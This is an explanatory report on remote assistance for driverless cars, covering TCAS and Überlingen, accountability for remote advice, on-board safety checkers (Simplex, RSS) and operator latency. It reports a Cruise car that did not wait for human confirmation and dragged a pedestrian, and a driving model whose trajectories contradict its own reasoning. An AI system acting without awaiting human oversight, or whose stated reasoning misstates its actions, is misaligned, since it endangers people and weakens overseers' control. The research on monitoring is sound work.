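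On 25 August 2026 AVSC published a second best-practice document, AVSC (2026), on the training, qualification and assessment of remote assistants and the human factors that affect their performance. The 2023 document may gain some international standing, because the United Nations working group proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises would cite it in guidance on automated driving.

### The collision over Überlingen

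Aviation has a rule for crews who receive opposite instructions from a person on the ground and a computer on board. The accident that did most to establish it happened over Überlingen, Germany, on the night of 1 July 2002.

A Russian airliner and a DHL cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was working two screens alone, with some of his equipment out of service, and he noticed the conflict late. About 43 seconds before the collision, he told the Russian crew to descend. Seven seconds later, the collision-avoidance computers on the two aircraft issued instructions for the airliner to climb and the cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed the computer, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

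The computers were units of TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system. Each unit interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time left before the closest approach, which is roughly the distance between the two aircraft divided by their closing speed. Two jets 10 nautical miles apart and closing at 1,000 knots have 36 seconds. At cruising height, when the estimate falls to about 35 seconds, the unit instructs the pilots to climb or descend. The two units first exchange messages so that they pick opposite directions, and this works only if neither crew does the reverse of what its unit instructs.

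The aircraft collided about 1,100 feet below their cruising height because the cargo jet's crew followed TCAS while the airliner's crew followed the controller. If both crews had followed TCAS, the aircraft would have moved apart. If the cargo jet had ignored TCAS and stayed level, the airliner would probably have passed beneath it. German investigators found in 2004 that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory.

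The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency that sets the rules for air travel, had by then clarified its procedures. A pilot must follow a TCAS instruction even when it contradicts the controller's, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. Once the pilot has reported the instruction, the controller must not try to change the flight path until the crew reports that the risk of collision is over.

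Much of this supports the companies. In the last seconds before a collision, the equipment on board has better data than a person on the ground, who may not know what instructions it has given. Who has authority must also be settled in advance, because nobody can negotiate it in half a minute. A remote operator should likewise not intervene while the ADS is braking for a child.

But the rule covers only those last seconds. For the rest of the flight, outside emergencies, the crew must follow the controller's clearance or ask to change it. A driverless car waiting behind a school bus faces no comparable emergency. Under the same arrangement, a person outside the vehicle could decide whether it sets off, while the vehicle would decide how to respond if someone steps out.

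TCAS is also a poor analogy for an ADS. It is a separate device with one narrow job, and it doesn't plan the flight or rate its own plan. The companies let the same system that proposed the manoeuvre make the final decision, which is closer to letting an autopilot overrule the controller. TCAS can also rely on a matching unit in the other aircraft and usually on empty air above or below, whereas cyclists carry no transponders and a car has only the width of the road to manoeuvre in. The rule also leaves a pilot on board to judge when obeying the computer would be dangerous, and a driverless car has nobody to make that judgement.

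The exception matters because an on-board system can misread a situation completely. Koopman, in *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles*, describes the crash in San Francisco in which a Cruise robotaxi struck a pedestrian and trapped her underneath. The car alerted its remote centre, but it had misdiagnosed the crash and did not wait for a reply. It began to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. If the car had had to wait, a person looking at the video might have kept it still.

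Waymo's letter shows that the problem could recur in some form. Waymo's ADS pulls over after detecting a collision "with or without" confirmation from an operator. Pulling over is sensible after a bump on a busy road but would be terrible with somebody under the car. Waymo did not explain in the letter how its software tells these situations apart.

### Who answers for bad advice

Koopman's main objection to the industry's model concerns responsibility. Remote assistants may have to interpret a police officer's gestures, decide whether a shape on the road is a person or a trick of the light, or judge whether a car can move after a crash that may have involved a pedestrian. Koopman bases responsibility on whether the assistant's decision can hurt someone, not on whether she has a steering wheel.

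His real-world example is from January 2024, when a Waymo car ran a red light after a remote operator gave it a mistaken command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, though there were no reports of injuries. On the industry's account, the ADS was driving and the operator was not, so she was not responsible for safety, even though software cannot be held accountable.

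In *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, Koopman develops the point with a thought experiment about a streetcar driver. The streetcar follows a fixed path, so her only task is to stop and go at traffic lights. She mistakes a red light for a green one, accelerates and hits someone. Nobody would doubt that she was driving or that she was at fault.

Koopman then changes the job a little at a time. The driver moves to a remote centre, with a video feed and the same pedals. Buttons marked "stop" and "go" replace the pedals. Software takes over most of the lights and calls her only when its reading of the colour is uncertain. Engineers route her button press through a machine-learning system, where it becomes one input among many. Throughout, pressing "go" at a red light still sends the streetcar into the junction. In the last step, the company changes only her job title, to "remote assistant",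 and then claims that no person was driving. Koopman can find nothing in the sequence that ended her responsibility except the company's description of her job.

Software that can brake for a pedestrian even after the assistant has pressed "go" makes her mistakes less dangerous than a driver's, which affects how often people get hurt. It doesn't remove her duty to look carefully at the light, just as a doctor still has a duty to prescribe correctly when a pharmacist may catch the error.

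The gap could be costly for an injured person. A negligence claim requires a person who failed to take reasonable care. If no person was driving, the victim has to bring a product liability claim, which Koopman describes as more expensive and harder to win. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Yoshida, who interviewed Koopman, describes a bad case in which the company maintains that the assistant had no safety role and the victim's lawyers fail to prove a design flaw in the software.

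In their letters, the seven companies come closest to answering Koopman when they say that the software does all the driving and rejects unsafe advice. None of them mentions him. Nuro called its system the "only driver and operator of the vehicle" in driverless mode. Waymo wrote that it tests every software release to see whether the ADS performs as designed when it has to refuse an unsafe path. Koopman (2026) wrote "Apparently not for school buses" in conference slides, in answer to the claim that the computer rejects bad advice.

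Waymo's own description of its practice also casts doubt on the idea that assistants have no part in safety. In a filing with California's utilities regulator about the San Francisco blackout, Waymo explained that its cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but may ask remote staff to verify that it is "safe and appropriate to proceed". Staff who verify this have a safety role in the ordinary sense of the term, however the best practice describes it.

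The ADS needs strong evidence of its own to reject a bad answer from a human operator. Suppose it combines its evidence with the answer as a statistician would, by multiplying its own odds that a move is safe by the strength of the answer. The companies have not described their methods in this detail, and the figures here are invented. If operators are right 99 times in 100, a "go" multiplies the odds by 99. An ADS that has clearly detected a cyclist might put the odds of a clear path at 1 to 10,000. A mistaken "go" raises them to only about 1 to 100, so the car waits. An ADS that cannot tell whether a light is red or green starts at even odds. The same mistaken "go" raises them to 99 to 1, so the car drives through the red light.

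The cases of the cyclist in Waymo's video and the moped rider at the red light are consistent, because the vehicle can reject advice that conflicts with something it has already detected but has very little basis for rejecting the answer to a question it could not settle itself. Koopman makes a similar point about his streetcar. The software will almost certainly move the streetcar when the assistant presses "go", because she was asked to decide whether it should go.

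His remedy could still leave the final decision to the vehicle. He would hold the manufacturer responsible for negligent driving whenever the computer is engaged, as a human driver would be, and would treat accepting bad advice as the computer's fault. When the computer cannot handle a situation, he would have it hand full responsibility to a qualified human driver, remote or on board. In an article on Waymo's overseas staff, he suggests that the company's cars arguably drop to Level 2, at which a human supervises the driving, for a few tens of seconds while they request help. He would also have states require remote staff to hold the right licence, work within the courts' jurisdiction and leave a record of who handled each request.

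Koopman strongly advises against making the assistants liable, because a company could then blame an employee for a fault in its system.

Manufacturer responsibility fits the companies' own claims rather well. If the ADS is the only driver, as Nuro says, the company that built it can reasonably be held responsible for its driving, including its decisions to follow a human's advice. The company would then have a strong financial reason to find out how often its vehicles follow bad advice, which none of the seven companies told the senator.

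## The case for an automatic checker on board

TCAS works partly because it is separate from the equipment that flies the aircraft. A driverless vehicle could carry a similar on-board checker that plays no part in planning the drive but can block or replace the planner's output. The checker would have final control over any manoeuvre that could cause a crash within seconds, overriding both the planner and remote staff if necessary. Remote staff would still handle less urgent decisions.

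An on-board checker is faster than a remote operator because it doesn't wait for a radio link or a human decision. It also tests every trajectory before the vehicle carries it out, including those the planner rates as safe, whereas the remote veto covers only the manoeuvres that the vehicle flags.

### Planner, monitor and fallback

Engineers call this pattern doer/checker. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a version in which a monitor receives the vehicle's state, the tracks of relevant objects and the planned trajectory, and returns either "allow" or "intervene".

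Monitoring is much easier than driving because the monitor only has to check whether one trajectory is safe, while the planner has to find a good one among a great many. The monitor can therefore be simple enough for engineers to verify, which they cannot yet do for a large neural network.

The best-known form is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha pioneered for control systems. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test new controllers safely on critical systems and update them while the systems were running. In a vehicle, it works like this:

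1. A complex planner proposes a trajectory for the next few seconds.
2. A simpler, verified monitor tests whether the trajectory would keep the vehicle inside a "safe set" of positions and speeds.
3. If the trajectory passes, the vehicle follows it.
4. If the trajectory fails, a fallback controller takes over, typically by braking.
5. Once the situation allows, the planner gets control back, a step that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) adds to its formal model of the switch.

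A state belongs to the safe set only if the fallback can keep the vehicle safe from there on. If the fallback is to brake, a car halfway across a level crossing is outside the set, even if it has not collided with anything. The monitor therefore has to keep the car off the crossing unless there is room for it on the far side.

The design in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) runs the test by computing the region the vehicle could reach over a short period under the planner's command, and the region another vehicle could reach in the same period. If the two regions overlap, or the first vehicle's region touches an obstacle, the fallback takes over.

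The fallback can be very crude. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps military jets from flying into the ground, whose fallback is a preset roll and pull. Some engineers insist on verifying such a fallback in advance, while others let the computer check it during operation, so that the system always has a recently computed safe trajectory to revert to. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues proved that checks during operation can replace advance verification. In one of their case studies, neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands still kept groups of F-16s from colliding.

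A checker can also let the planner replace a rejected trajectory. In *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), the safety layer reports to the planner which constraint its trajectory broke and requests a new trajectory. The safety layer imposes its own action only if the new trajectory also fails.

### A following distance as a formula

The monitor needs a precise definition of "safe". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed one called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). All three researchers worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. They argued that test driving alone could never establish safety, because a company would have to drive about 30 billion miles to show that a car's decisions cause no more than one death per billion hours, and would have to start again after every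 software change.

RSS does not promise that a car will never crash, because a car boxed in on a motorway cannot prevent the others from hitting it. It aims for a car that never *causes* a crash. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

*d* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *u*² / 2*B*

where

- *v* is the speed of the rear car and *u* the speed of the front car;
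- *ρ* is the rear car's reaction time;
- *a* is the hardest the rear car might accelerate during that reaction time;
- *b* is the least braking the rear car will apply afterwards;
- *B* is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car covers. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

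Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues wanted regulators to set the other values, so these are only illustrative: a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of at least 4 m/s² for the rear car and at most 8 m/s² for the front car. The required gap is then 6.9 + 0.3 + 27.7 − 12.1, or about 23 metres. If the rear car had to wait three seconds for a remote human before braking, the same formula would require 88 metres.

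When the gap becomes too small, the rear car must brake by at least *b* after its reaction time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car obeying this rule never hits the car in front, provided the front car does not brake harder than *B* or roll backwards. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later restated the safe distances and required responses as theorems for formal verification.

Two cars driving towards each other need a gap that covers both their stopping distances. With the same values, that is about 70 metres if each is travelling at 50 km/h. A checker would apply this sort of limit to a vehicle crossing a double yellow line to pass a parked van.

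During a lane change, the rule also applies sideways. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only when two cars are too close both along the road and across it. Suppose the planner proposes a move left, behind a van 15 metres ahead in the next lane, with both vehicles at 50 km/h. The gap along the road is already 8 metres too short, but that is harmless while the vehicles stay in separate lanes. If the car drifts left until the sideways gap falls below its own minimum, RSS requires the car to stop moving sideways.

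Before the car starts to change lanes, a checker that receives the planned trajectory can detect that the move would break a limit. It rejects the lane change, and the car stays in its lane. The planner can then have the car drop back and propose the move again. No human has to look at an image, and the record shows which limit the plan broke.

### What the checker cannot know

All of these calculations depend on the checker having the van's correct position. If it reads the same list of objects as the planner, any omission or error in that list affects both. This common-mode fault also limits a remote human who looks through the vehicle's cameras.

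An automatic checker benefits from having its own perception. Bansal and colleagues give their safety layer a separate detector, which applies plain geometry to laser-scanner data instead of using machine learning. It is guaranteed to detect an obstacle at distance *x* if the obstacle's height is at least *kx* + *b*, where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the method. If *k* were 0.01 and *b* were 0.2 metres (invented values), the guarantee at 30 metres would cover anything at least half a metre tall, but might not cover a person lying in the road.

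They also worked out which outputs of the learned software the safety layer may use. Lane markings are allowed, because a fault in lane detection does not cause a fault in obstacle detection. The safety layer may not use any input to the learned obstacle detector, because one fault could then make both the detector and the safety layer fail.

Even so, their guarantee assumes that every sensor works and that obstacles are stationary or moving away. They describe crossing traffic as an open problem. The assumption about obstacles suits a motorway with separated carriageways, but not a city street, where many things cross a vehicle's path.

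Checkers that handle moving traffic have to make assumptions about what other people will do. The reachability design assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for the next moment, and RSS assumes that the front car never brakes harder than *B*. A more cautious designer could raise *B*, but raising it without limit amounts to assuming that every car ahead is standing still. The gap in the example then rises from 23 to 35 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that traffic could not flow normally under such an assumption.

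Better sensors would not solve every problem with a checker either. *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker with five rules, which cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians, and steering at speed. The red-light rule forces the car to stop even when a police officer is waving it through. No rule covers an officer's hand signal to stop at a green light, and the pedestrian rule might stop the car only if she is standing in its way.

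Adding a rule about police officers would require software that recognises an officer and interprets her gesture, which would make the checker too complex to verify.

A remote human can decide whether the car should cross on red, because the car can wait at the light while she looks. A designer could let her suspend the red-light rule for one crossing and leave the collision rule in force. Her "go" would then address the legal question of crossing on red, but it could not send the car into a cyclist the checker had detected.

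### Results in simulation

Several groups have recently tested checkers on learned planners. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues attached theirs to a trained driving agent and ran it on Fail2Drive, a set of simulated routes with rare hazards. Each route is paired with another that has the same hazard but unfamiliar objects. The checker acts just before a command reaches the vehicle. If the command breaks any of the checker's five rules, the checker replaces it with the nearest command that satisfies them all.

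*AutoAgent0* (2026) describes a more elaborate system, tested on the same benchmark with a different planner. It adds a rule-based check, then a second look at what the sensors have detected, and finally a "recovery" stage. If the check has rejected everything the planner offered, a model that can interpret images and text picks another manoeuvre.

*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) reports a simpler test, in which three to five vehicles cross a junction on fixed paths and the filter controls only their speed.

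| Checker | Collisions without it | Collisions with it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patiño Idarraga and colleagues | Pedestrians on 6.3% of routes, fixed objects on 15.0%, vehicles on 4.7% | 3.0%, 7.7% and 3.3% | Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points |
| *AutoAgent0*, rule-based check only | 0.445 per route | 0.095 per route | Successful routes fell from 63.4% to 60.0% |
| *AutoAgent0*, full system | 0.445 per route | 0.145 per route | Recovery decisions take seconds; successful routes rose to 83.4% |
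| *Sampling-Based Safety Filter* | 4, 12 and 15 of 100 cases | None | Some interventions where no collision would have followed |

*A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) reports that its filter prevented every collision by a deliberately undertrained driving policy. Without the filter, the policy caused between 7 and 28.6 collisions per 30-second run, depending on the scenario. This is strong evidence that the filter's geometry works, but much weaker evidence that the filter would prevent collisions on streets where a sensor might miss something.

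The Fail2Drive results are more informative because perception can fail there. A simple check prevents about 30% to 80% of collisions, depending on the system and the type of collision. The main drawback is that the car stops or slows down more. The agent by Patiño Idarraga and colleagues already drove well on the familiar routes, and the checker lowered its driving score there from 90.2 to 86.7. They treat that loss as a measure of needless intervention.

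Braking alone can leave a car stuck. When *AutoAgent0* tested a braking rule based on RSS, successful routes fell from 63.8% to 55.6%. Adding a recovery stage got cars moving again but raised collisions per route from 0.050 with the first two stages to 0.145. A checker that lets the car try to get around an obstacle gives up some of the safety it gained by stopping.

Perception remained the main bottleneck. When the simulator supplied the true positions of objects, the full system's success rate rose from 83.4% to 90.3%, but the system still failed in some cases.

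Other researchers use language models as monitors. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested whether a driving model's trajectory matches its own written reasoning, for example whether it changes lane after announcing a lane change. They found that a third of 150 pieces of reasoning were unreliable, mostly because they described things not in the scene. Among the 100 reliable ones, 26 trajectories contradicted the reasoning, and 7 of those were unsafe. Two of the 74 consistent trajectories were also unsafe. A monitor that flagged every contradiction would therefore raise 19 false alarms and still miss two unsafe trajectories.

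*Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents a method that aims to keep a monitor's probability of missing an unsafe trajectory below a level the user chooses. This target alone does not limit needless stops, because a monitor that rejected every trajectory would meet it.

### Automation that overrides a human driver

An automatic checker can supervise human operators as well as planning software. *Driver Override for Safety-Critical Vehicles and Networks* (Atkins, SAE International, 2009) proposed that a human operator should keep ultimate authority until the vehicle faces "grave risk", at which point the automation would take over, but only to restore a safe state.

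An on-board checker has to monitor the vehicle continuously, predict the risk over the next moments, and work out an escape. It warns the operator if there is time. It intervenes at the last moment when escape is still possible, so that the operator can correct her own mistake first. Atkins developed the idea for aircraft that were damaged or about to fly into the ground, and discussed how it might apply to road vehicles.

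An automatic checker on board suits remote driving well. One of Tesla's remote operators drove a car into a metal fence at 8 mph. At that speed, with braking of 4 m/s² and a delay of 0.2 seconds, a car needs about 2.3 metres to stop. An automatic override could have left the operator in charge until the car was about that far from the fence and still prevented the collision.

Whether the automation would have intervened depends on what counts as grave. If the threshold is a serious injury, it would not have intervened in a slow collision with a fence. A lower threshold would protect the fence but might also stop an operator from squeezing past an obstacle, which is often why she took control. Designers must still choose this threshold, because Atkins's rule determines only who has authority in an emergency.

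### A second judge in the cloud

A computer on a vehicle has limited power and stays in service for years, so some researchers would run part of the judgment in a data centre. In *Leveraging Cloud Computing to Make Autonomous Vehicles Safer*, Schafhalter, Kalra and colleagues compared the same object detectors on vehicle and cloud processors. One detector took 859 milliseconds on the vehicle's processor and 147 in the cloud.

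They then measured the 5G connection while driving a San Francisco route that robotaxis already used. The median round trip took 68 milliseconds, so the cloud would usually return that detector's answer much sooner. But a tenth of round trips took at least 336 milliseconds, and one in a hundred took at least three seconds.

Their design therefore runs both versions at once. The vehicle sends data to the cloud with a deadline and computes its own answer in the meantime. If the cloud's answer arrives in time, the vehicle uses it; otherwise it uses its own. In a simulated traffic jam, when the car was travelling at 18 metres per second and the cloud took three seconds to answer, a car that relied only on the cloud did worse than one that relied only on its own computer.

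The cloud can also supply information that no single vehicle has. In another simulation, a car ran a red light from behind an obstruction, and neither on-board nor cloud object detection prevented the crash. The driverless car braked in time only when the cloud sent it the hidden car's position, which requires the hidden car to share its location.

Large language models are less promising for making remote judgements in an emergency. The recovery decisions in *AutoAgent0* depend on such a model and take seconds, while a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres per second. A large language model could still help a car that is already waiting.

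Security is another reason to keep a checker on board. *Multi-Staged Framework for Safety Analysis of Offloaded Services* (2026) argues that nobody can rule out attacks on remote services, so the vehicle will always need a local safety check.

### The combination engineers favour

Much of this research points towards a division of work in which a learned planner drives, a simpler checker on board can block any trajectory, and people or larger computers elsewhere help when the vehicle has time to wait. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of learned driving systems, predicts that practical vehicles will need a mechanism to constrain or monitor the planner while it drives. It notes that the public evidence for learned planners still consists mostly of benchmark scores, with few formal guarantees.

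The engineering reasons for an on-board checker are fairly persuasive. The checker works when the network connection fails, and it can test plans that nobody flagged. Engineers can also trace each intervention to a rule, which they cannot do when a neural network changes a plan. Remote humans can handle the situations that the rules do not cover.

The remote operator and the on-board checker could have authority over different questions. The operator could keep a waiting car stopped or waive a traffic rule, but only the checker could confirm that the path was physically clear. The car would set off only if the operator allowed it and the checker found the path clear. This would limit the harm from many bad commands, but it would also leave more cars standing still.

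An automatic checker on board would not necessarily have stopped the car in Austin. The car had room to pass the school bus without a crash, so a rule against collisions might not have blocked it. A rule against passing a loading school bus would have helped only if the checker could recognise one itself, and the car had requested human help precisely because its software was uncertain.

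## Whether a remote human has time to decide

A remote operator can hold a car at a stop or let it pass a red light only if her answer arrives in time. The response time runs from when the vehicle flags the situation to when it carries out her answer. Senators and companies have argued mostly about latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator, but latency is usually a small part of the response time.

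### Where the time goes

*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (Provost, Hawlader and colleagues, 2026) measures the technical part of the delay on a real car, parked in Luxembourg City and linked to a remote driving station over commercial mobile networks. The researchers fixed motion sensors to both steering wheels and put a small light in front of the car's camera. When someone turned the wheel at the station, the car's wheel turned, the light came on, and a detector on the operator's screen registered the light. The whole loop took a median of 516 milliseconds over 4G and 498 over 5G.

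The mobile network accounted for only about 25 milliseconds of the delay. The camera took roughly 120 milliseconds to deliver a picture, and the car took roughly 270 to turn its wheel, though both figures are estimates based on the delay left after subtracting the measured parts. A faster network would therefore have done little to shorten this car's delay.

The same research vehicle sometimes had longer delays in an earlier test. Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues (2025), in *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving*, found that a picture took 202 milliseconds on average to get from the camera to the screen, and occasionally more than 300. The car took up to 750 milliseconds to follow a steering command, including the network delay. The researchers considered the system safe only below 20 km/h.

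The human part takes much longer. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) applies a standard psychological model in which the operator must first perceive the relevant things in the scene, then work out what they mean together, then predict what will happen next. She also has not been watching the scene beforehand. In the process that experts described for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), the operator connects to the vehicle only after receiving and confirming its notification.

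In *Interaction Methods for Teleoperation*, Nick, Käppler and Deml measured how long people take to answer a driverless vehicle's request for help. Their 18 participants, aged 19 to 35, handled requests from a simulated vehicle in six filmed traffic situations. They answered each in three ways: by labelling the obstacle, by drawing a path around it, or by tapping points for the vehicle to follow. From accepting a request to submitting an answer, they took an average of 28 seconds with labels, 34 with a drawn path and 36 with points. The differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

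Entering one of three labels takes very little time, so participants probably spent most of the 28 seconds reading the scene and the screens. However, they were not professional operators, and they got faster during the session, partly because they saw each scene three times.

Waymo's agents, who must pass a test on each type of request before they handle it live, are evidently quicker, answering in "a matter of seconds" on average. But that average may understate how long agents take. The ADS usually resolves a request before an agent answers, and in those cases the agent was probably slow. If the average covers only the answers that agents delivered, as Waymo's letter suggests, it leaves out many of the slowest cases.

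| Part of the response time | Plausible range | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Capturing and encoding the picture | About 160 ms | Provost and colleagues |
| Sending it to the centre | 15 to 300 ms | Provost and colleagues; Motional's figure, which may include encoding |
| Decoding and displaying it | About 20 ms | Provost and colleagues |
| Waiting for a free operator | No published figure | At Waymo, seconds at most on average, since its total is seconds |
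| Understanding the scene, deciding and entering the answer | A few seconds to 36 s | Waymo; Nick and colleagues |
| Sending the answer back | 10 to 80 ms | Provost and colleagues; Motional |
| Carrying it out | 270 to 750 ms for steering | Provost and colleagues; Testouri and colleagues |

The technical delays total about 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. An operator who needs 28 seconds takes at least twenty times as long as the equipment, and even one who needs only three seconds takes more than twice as long. A veto on a stationary car is a little faster because no steering wheel or brake has to move.

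The wait for an operator is the largest unknown. It can grow long when many vehicles request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco blackout. The companies probably have the data, since Motional told the senator that it judges its agents partly on how long they take to connect to a vehicle and resolve its request, and Waymo measures handling time.

### How far a car travels in the meantime

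A car at 50 km/h covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes at 6.4 m/s², which is firm braking on a dry road, it stops in 2.2 seconds and about 15 metres. Any distance it covers while waiting for a remote human's answer adds to that.

| Delay | Distance at 50 km/h | Share of the braking distance |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms | 2.1 m | About a seventh |
| 300 ms | 4.2 m | More than a quarter |
| 500 ms | 6.9 m | Nearly half |
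| 3 s | 42 m | Almost three times |
| 10 s | 139 m | More than nine times |
| 28 s | 389 m | About 26 times |

At a constant speed *v*, a car that can brake at deceleration *a* travels its braking distance in *v*/2*a* seconds. At 50 km/h this is 1.1 seconds, so a delay of that length doubles the distance the car needs to stop. A network delay of 150 or 300 milliseconds matters when space is tight, but it leaves the car most of its room to stop. A human decision that takes ten seconds uses up far more room, and it comes nearly eight seconds after a car that braked on its own would have stopped.

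### The latency that companies report

Senator Edward J. Markey's letter asked each company how long it takes a human to begin interacting after a vehicle's request, and how long it takes the vehicle to act after the human intervenes. The first interval would have included the wait for an operator. Most of the figures his office published cover only the one-way travel time of a signal.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
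|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 150 ms to centres in the US, 250 ms to those abroad (medians) | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to operator, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |

Waymo argued that physical distance affects latency much less than the route a signal takes through the network, and pointed out that its two American centres have the same latency although they are more than 1,000 miles apart. The senator's office replied that the company's own figures for the Philippines undermine this. The office has a point, because distance alone accounts for more than half of the extra 100 milliseconds. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal needs at least 60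 milliseconds to cross the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and the western United States.

But the extra 100 milliseconds matter very little for the help Waymo's agents give. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that time, and an agent takes seconds to answer from any location. The licensing and supervision of overseas staff may be a greater concern than the added delay.

The senator's office also asked whether a slow connection might have given the remote agent outdated information about the school bus in Austin. An ordinary delay is an unlikely explanation, because the bus was standing still and its stop arms were still out when the car passed. A picture from a quarter of a second earlier would have shown much the same scene. The delay would have had to be many seconds long to matter.

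### Why the worst cases matter more

Half of all messages take longer than the median delay, and some take much longer. On the San Francisco route that Schafhalter and colleagues measured, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 1 metre during the median round trip. The slowest 1% of round trips took three seconds or more, long enough for the car to travel at least 42 metres.

A one-in-a-hundred delay is also not rare for a large fleet. If its vehicles made 10,000 requests a day (an invented figure), about 100 would be delayed that long. Bad connections may also coincide with difficult scenes. A football crowd leaving a stadium can congest the mobile network and fill the street with pedestrians and police officers, so the vehicle is more likely to need help when the connection is poor.

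A designer has to plan for the slow cases because the vehicle needs a limit on how long it waits for each message. With a limit of 400 milliseconds, May Mobility's typical connection will nearly always be fast enough, but its worst case will fail. A three-second limit will allow almost every message to arrive, but some will arrive after the scene they respond to has changed.

The two published worst cases are hard to compare because neither is defined. A "worst case" could be the slowest message in a year or the slowest of every hundred messages. To get useful numbers, a regulator could ask every company for the time within which 99% and 99.9% of exchanges are completed, measured from when the vehicle sends its request to when it carries out the answer. The closest available figure is Waymo's "matter of seconds", which is an average.

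### Experiments on remote driving

The best-known limit on latency in remote driving is 300 milliseconds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay that long can make remote driving dangerous. The figure comes from a simulator study that Stefan Neumeier and colleagues published in 2019, in which 28 people drove a car remotely with a delay of 0, 150 or 300 milliseconds. Their tasks included parking, a double bend and a course of traffic cones.

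*Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026) reports that a delay of 150 milliseconds did not significantly impair driving, but 300 milliseconds clearly did, particularly among the cones. In simpler or slower tasks, people often coped with 300 milliseconds. The study supports the claim that driving gets worse at about 300 milliseconds, but calling that delay "dangerous" goes somewhat further than the evidence.

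In the talk *Measuring the Feasibility of Teleoperated Driving in Mobile Networks*, Neumeier (2019) took 300 milliseconds as the longest delay a remote driver could tolerate, allowing 50 for sensors and actuators and 250 for the network. In the car that Provost and colleagues tested, the camera and steering alone took about 390 milliseconds, which exceeds the whole limit even without any network delay.

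Such comparisons are rough, because a simulator has its own delay. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues measured theirs at 413 milliseconds, so when they added 300 more, their drivers faced a total delay of about 700. Their 25 participants, with an average age of 27.5, drove a route with a rolling obstacle, pedestrians getting off a bus, a construction site and a faulty level crossing. The researchers added either 100 or 300 milliseconds, combined with better or worse video, and also included a drive with no added delay and the best picture.

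The longer delay made people correct their steering more often and raised their heart rates, but it did not significantly change their average speed. The crash rate was 2.3 times as high with 300 milliseconds of added delay as with 100. But there were few crashes, so the data are compatible with anything from about a third fewer crashes to more than seven times as many. The researchers nevertheless warn that the risk of rare, serious failures can grow while average performance barely changes. This worry is reasonable, but their experiment was too small to settle it.

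Work on robots gives a similar threshold. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people steering a mobile robot first became significantly slower and less accurate when the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues describe an older robot study in which delay had the same effect whether it came on the way to the operator or on the way back. If this also holds for cars, Motional's 300 milliseconds in one direction and 80 in the other would affect a remote driver the same way as 190 in each.

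Researchers disagree about whether variable delay makes remote driving harder. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites earlier work in which remote drivers coped better with a small, steady delay than with a highly variable one. This is plausible because a person can learn to steer slightly early if the delay is always the same. But variable delay did not consistently worsen driving in the 2019 simulator study.

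*Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) examined 183 occasions on Las Vegas streets when a safety driver in the car had to intervene because of the remote driver's performance. It lists latency among the problems that system designers need to address, along with the loss of physical feedback, since a remote driver cannot feel the car brake or lean.

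### Why remote assistance needs a different limit

All of these experiments tested people who were steering. A remote driver continuously turns the wheel, watches the result and adjusts. If the picture is half a second old, she keeps turning after the car has turned enough, then has to correct the other way. The delay affects every movement she makes, which explains why the participants in the simulator corrected their steering more often.

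In remote assistance, network delay affects each exchange only once in each direction. If an agent takes five seconds to answer and each signal takes 150 milliseconds, the network accounts for about 6% of the total time. Doubling the latency would delay the answer by another 0.3 seconds. Waymo and Zoox both made similar arguments, and they are right on this point.

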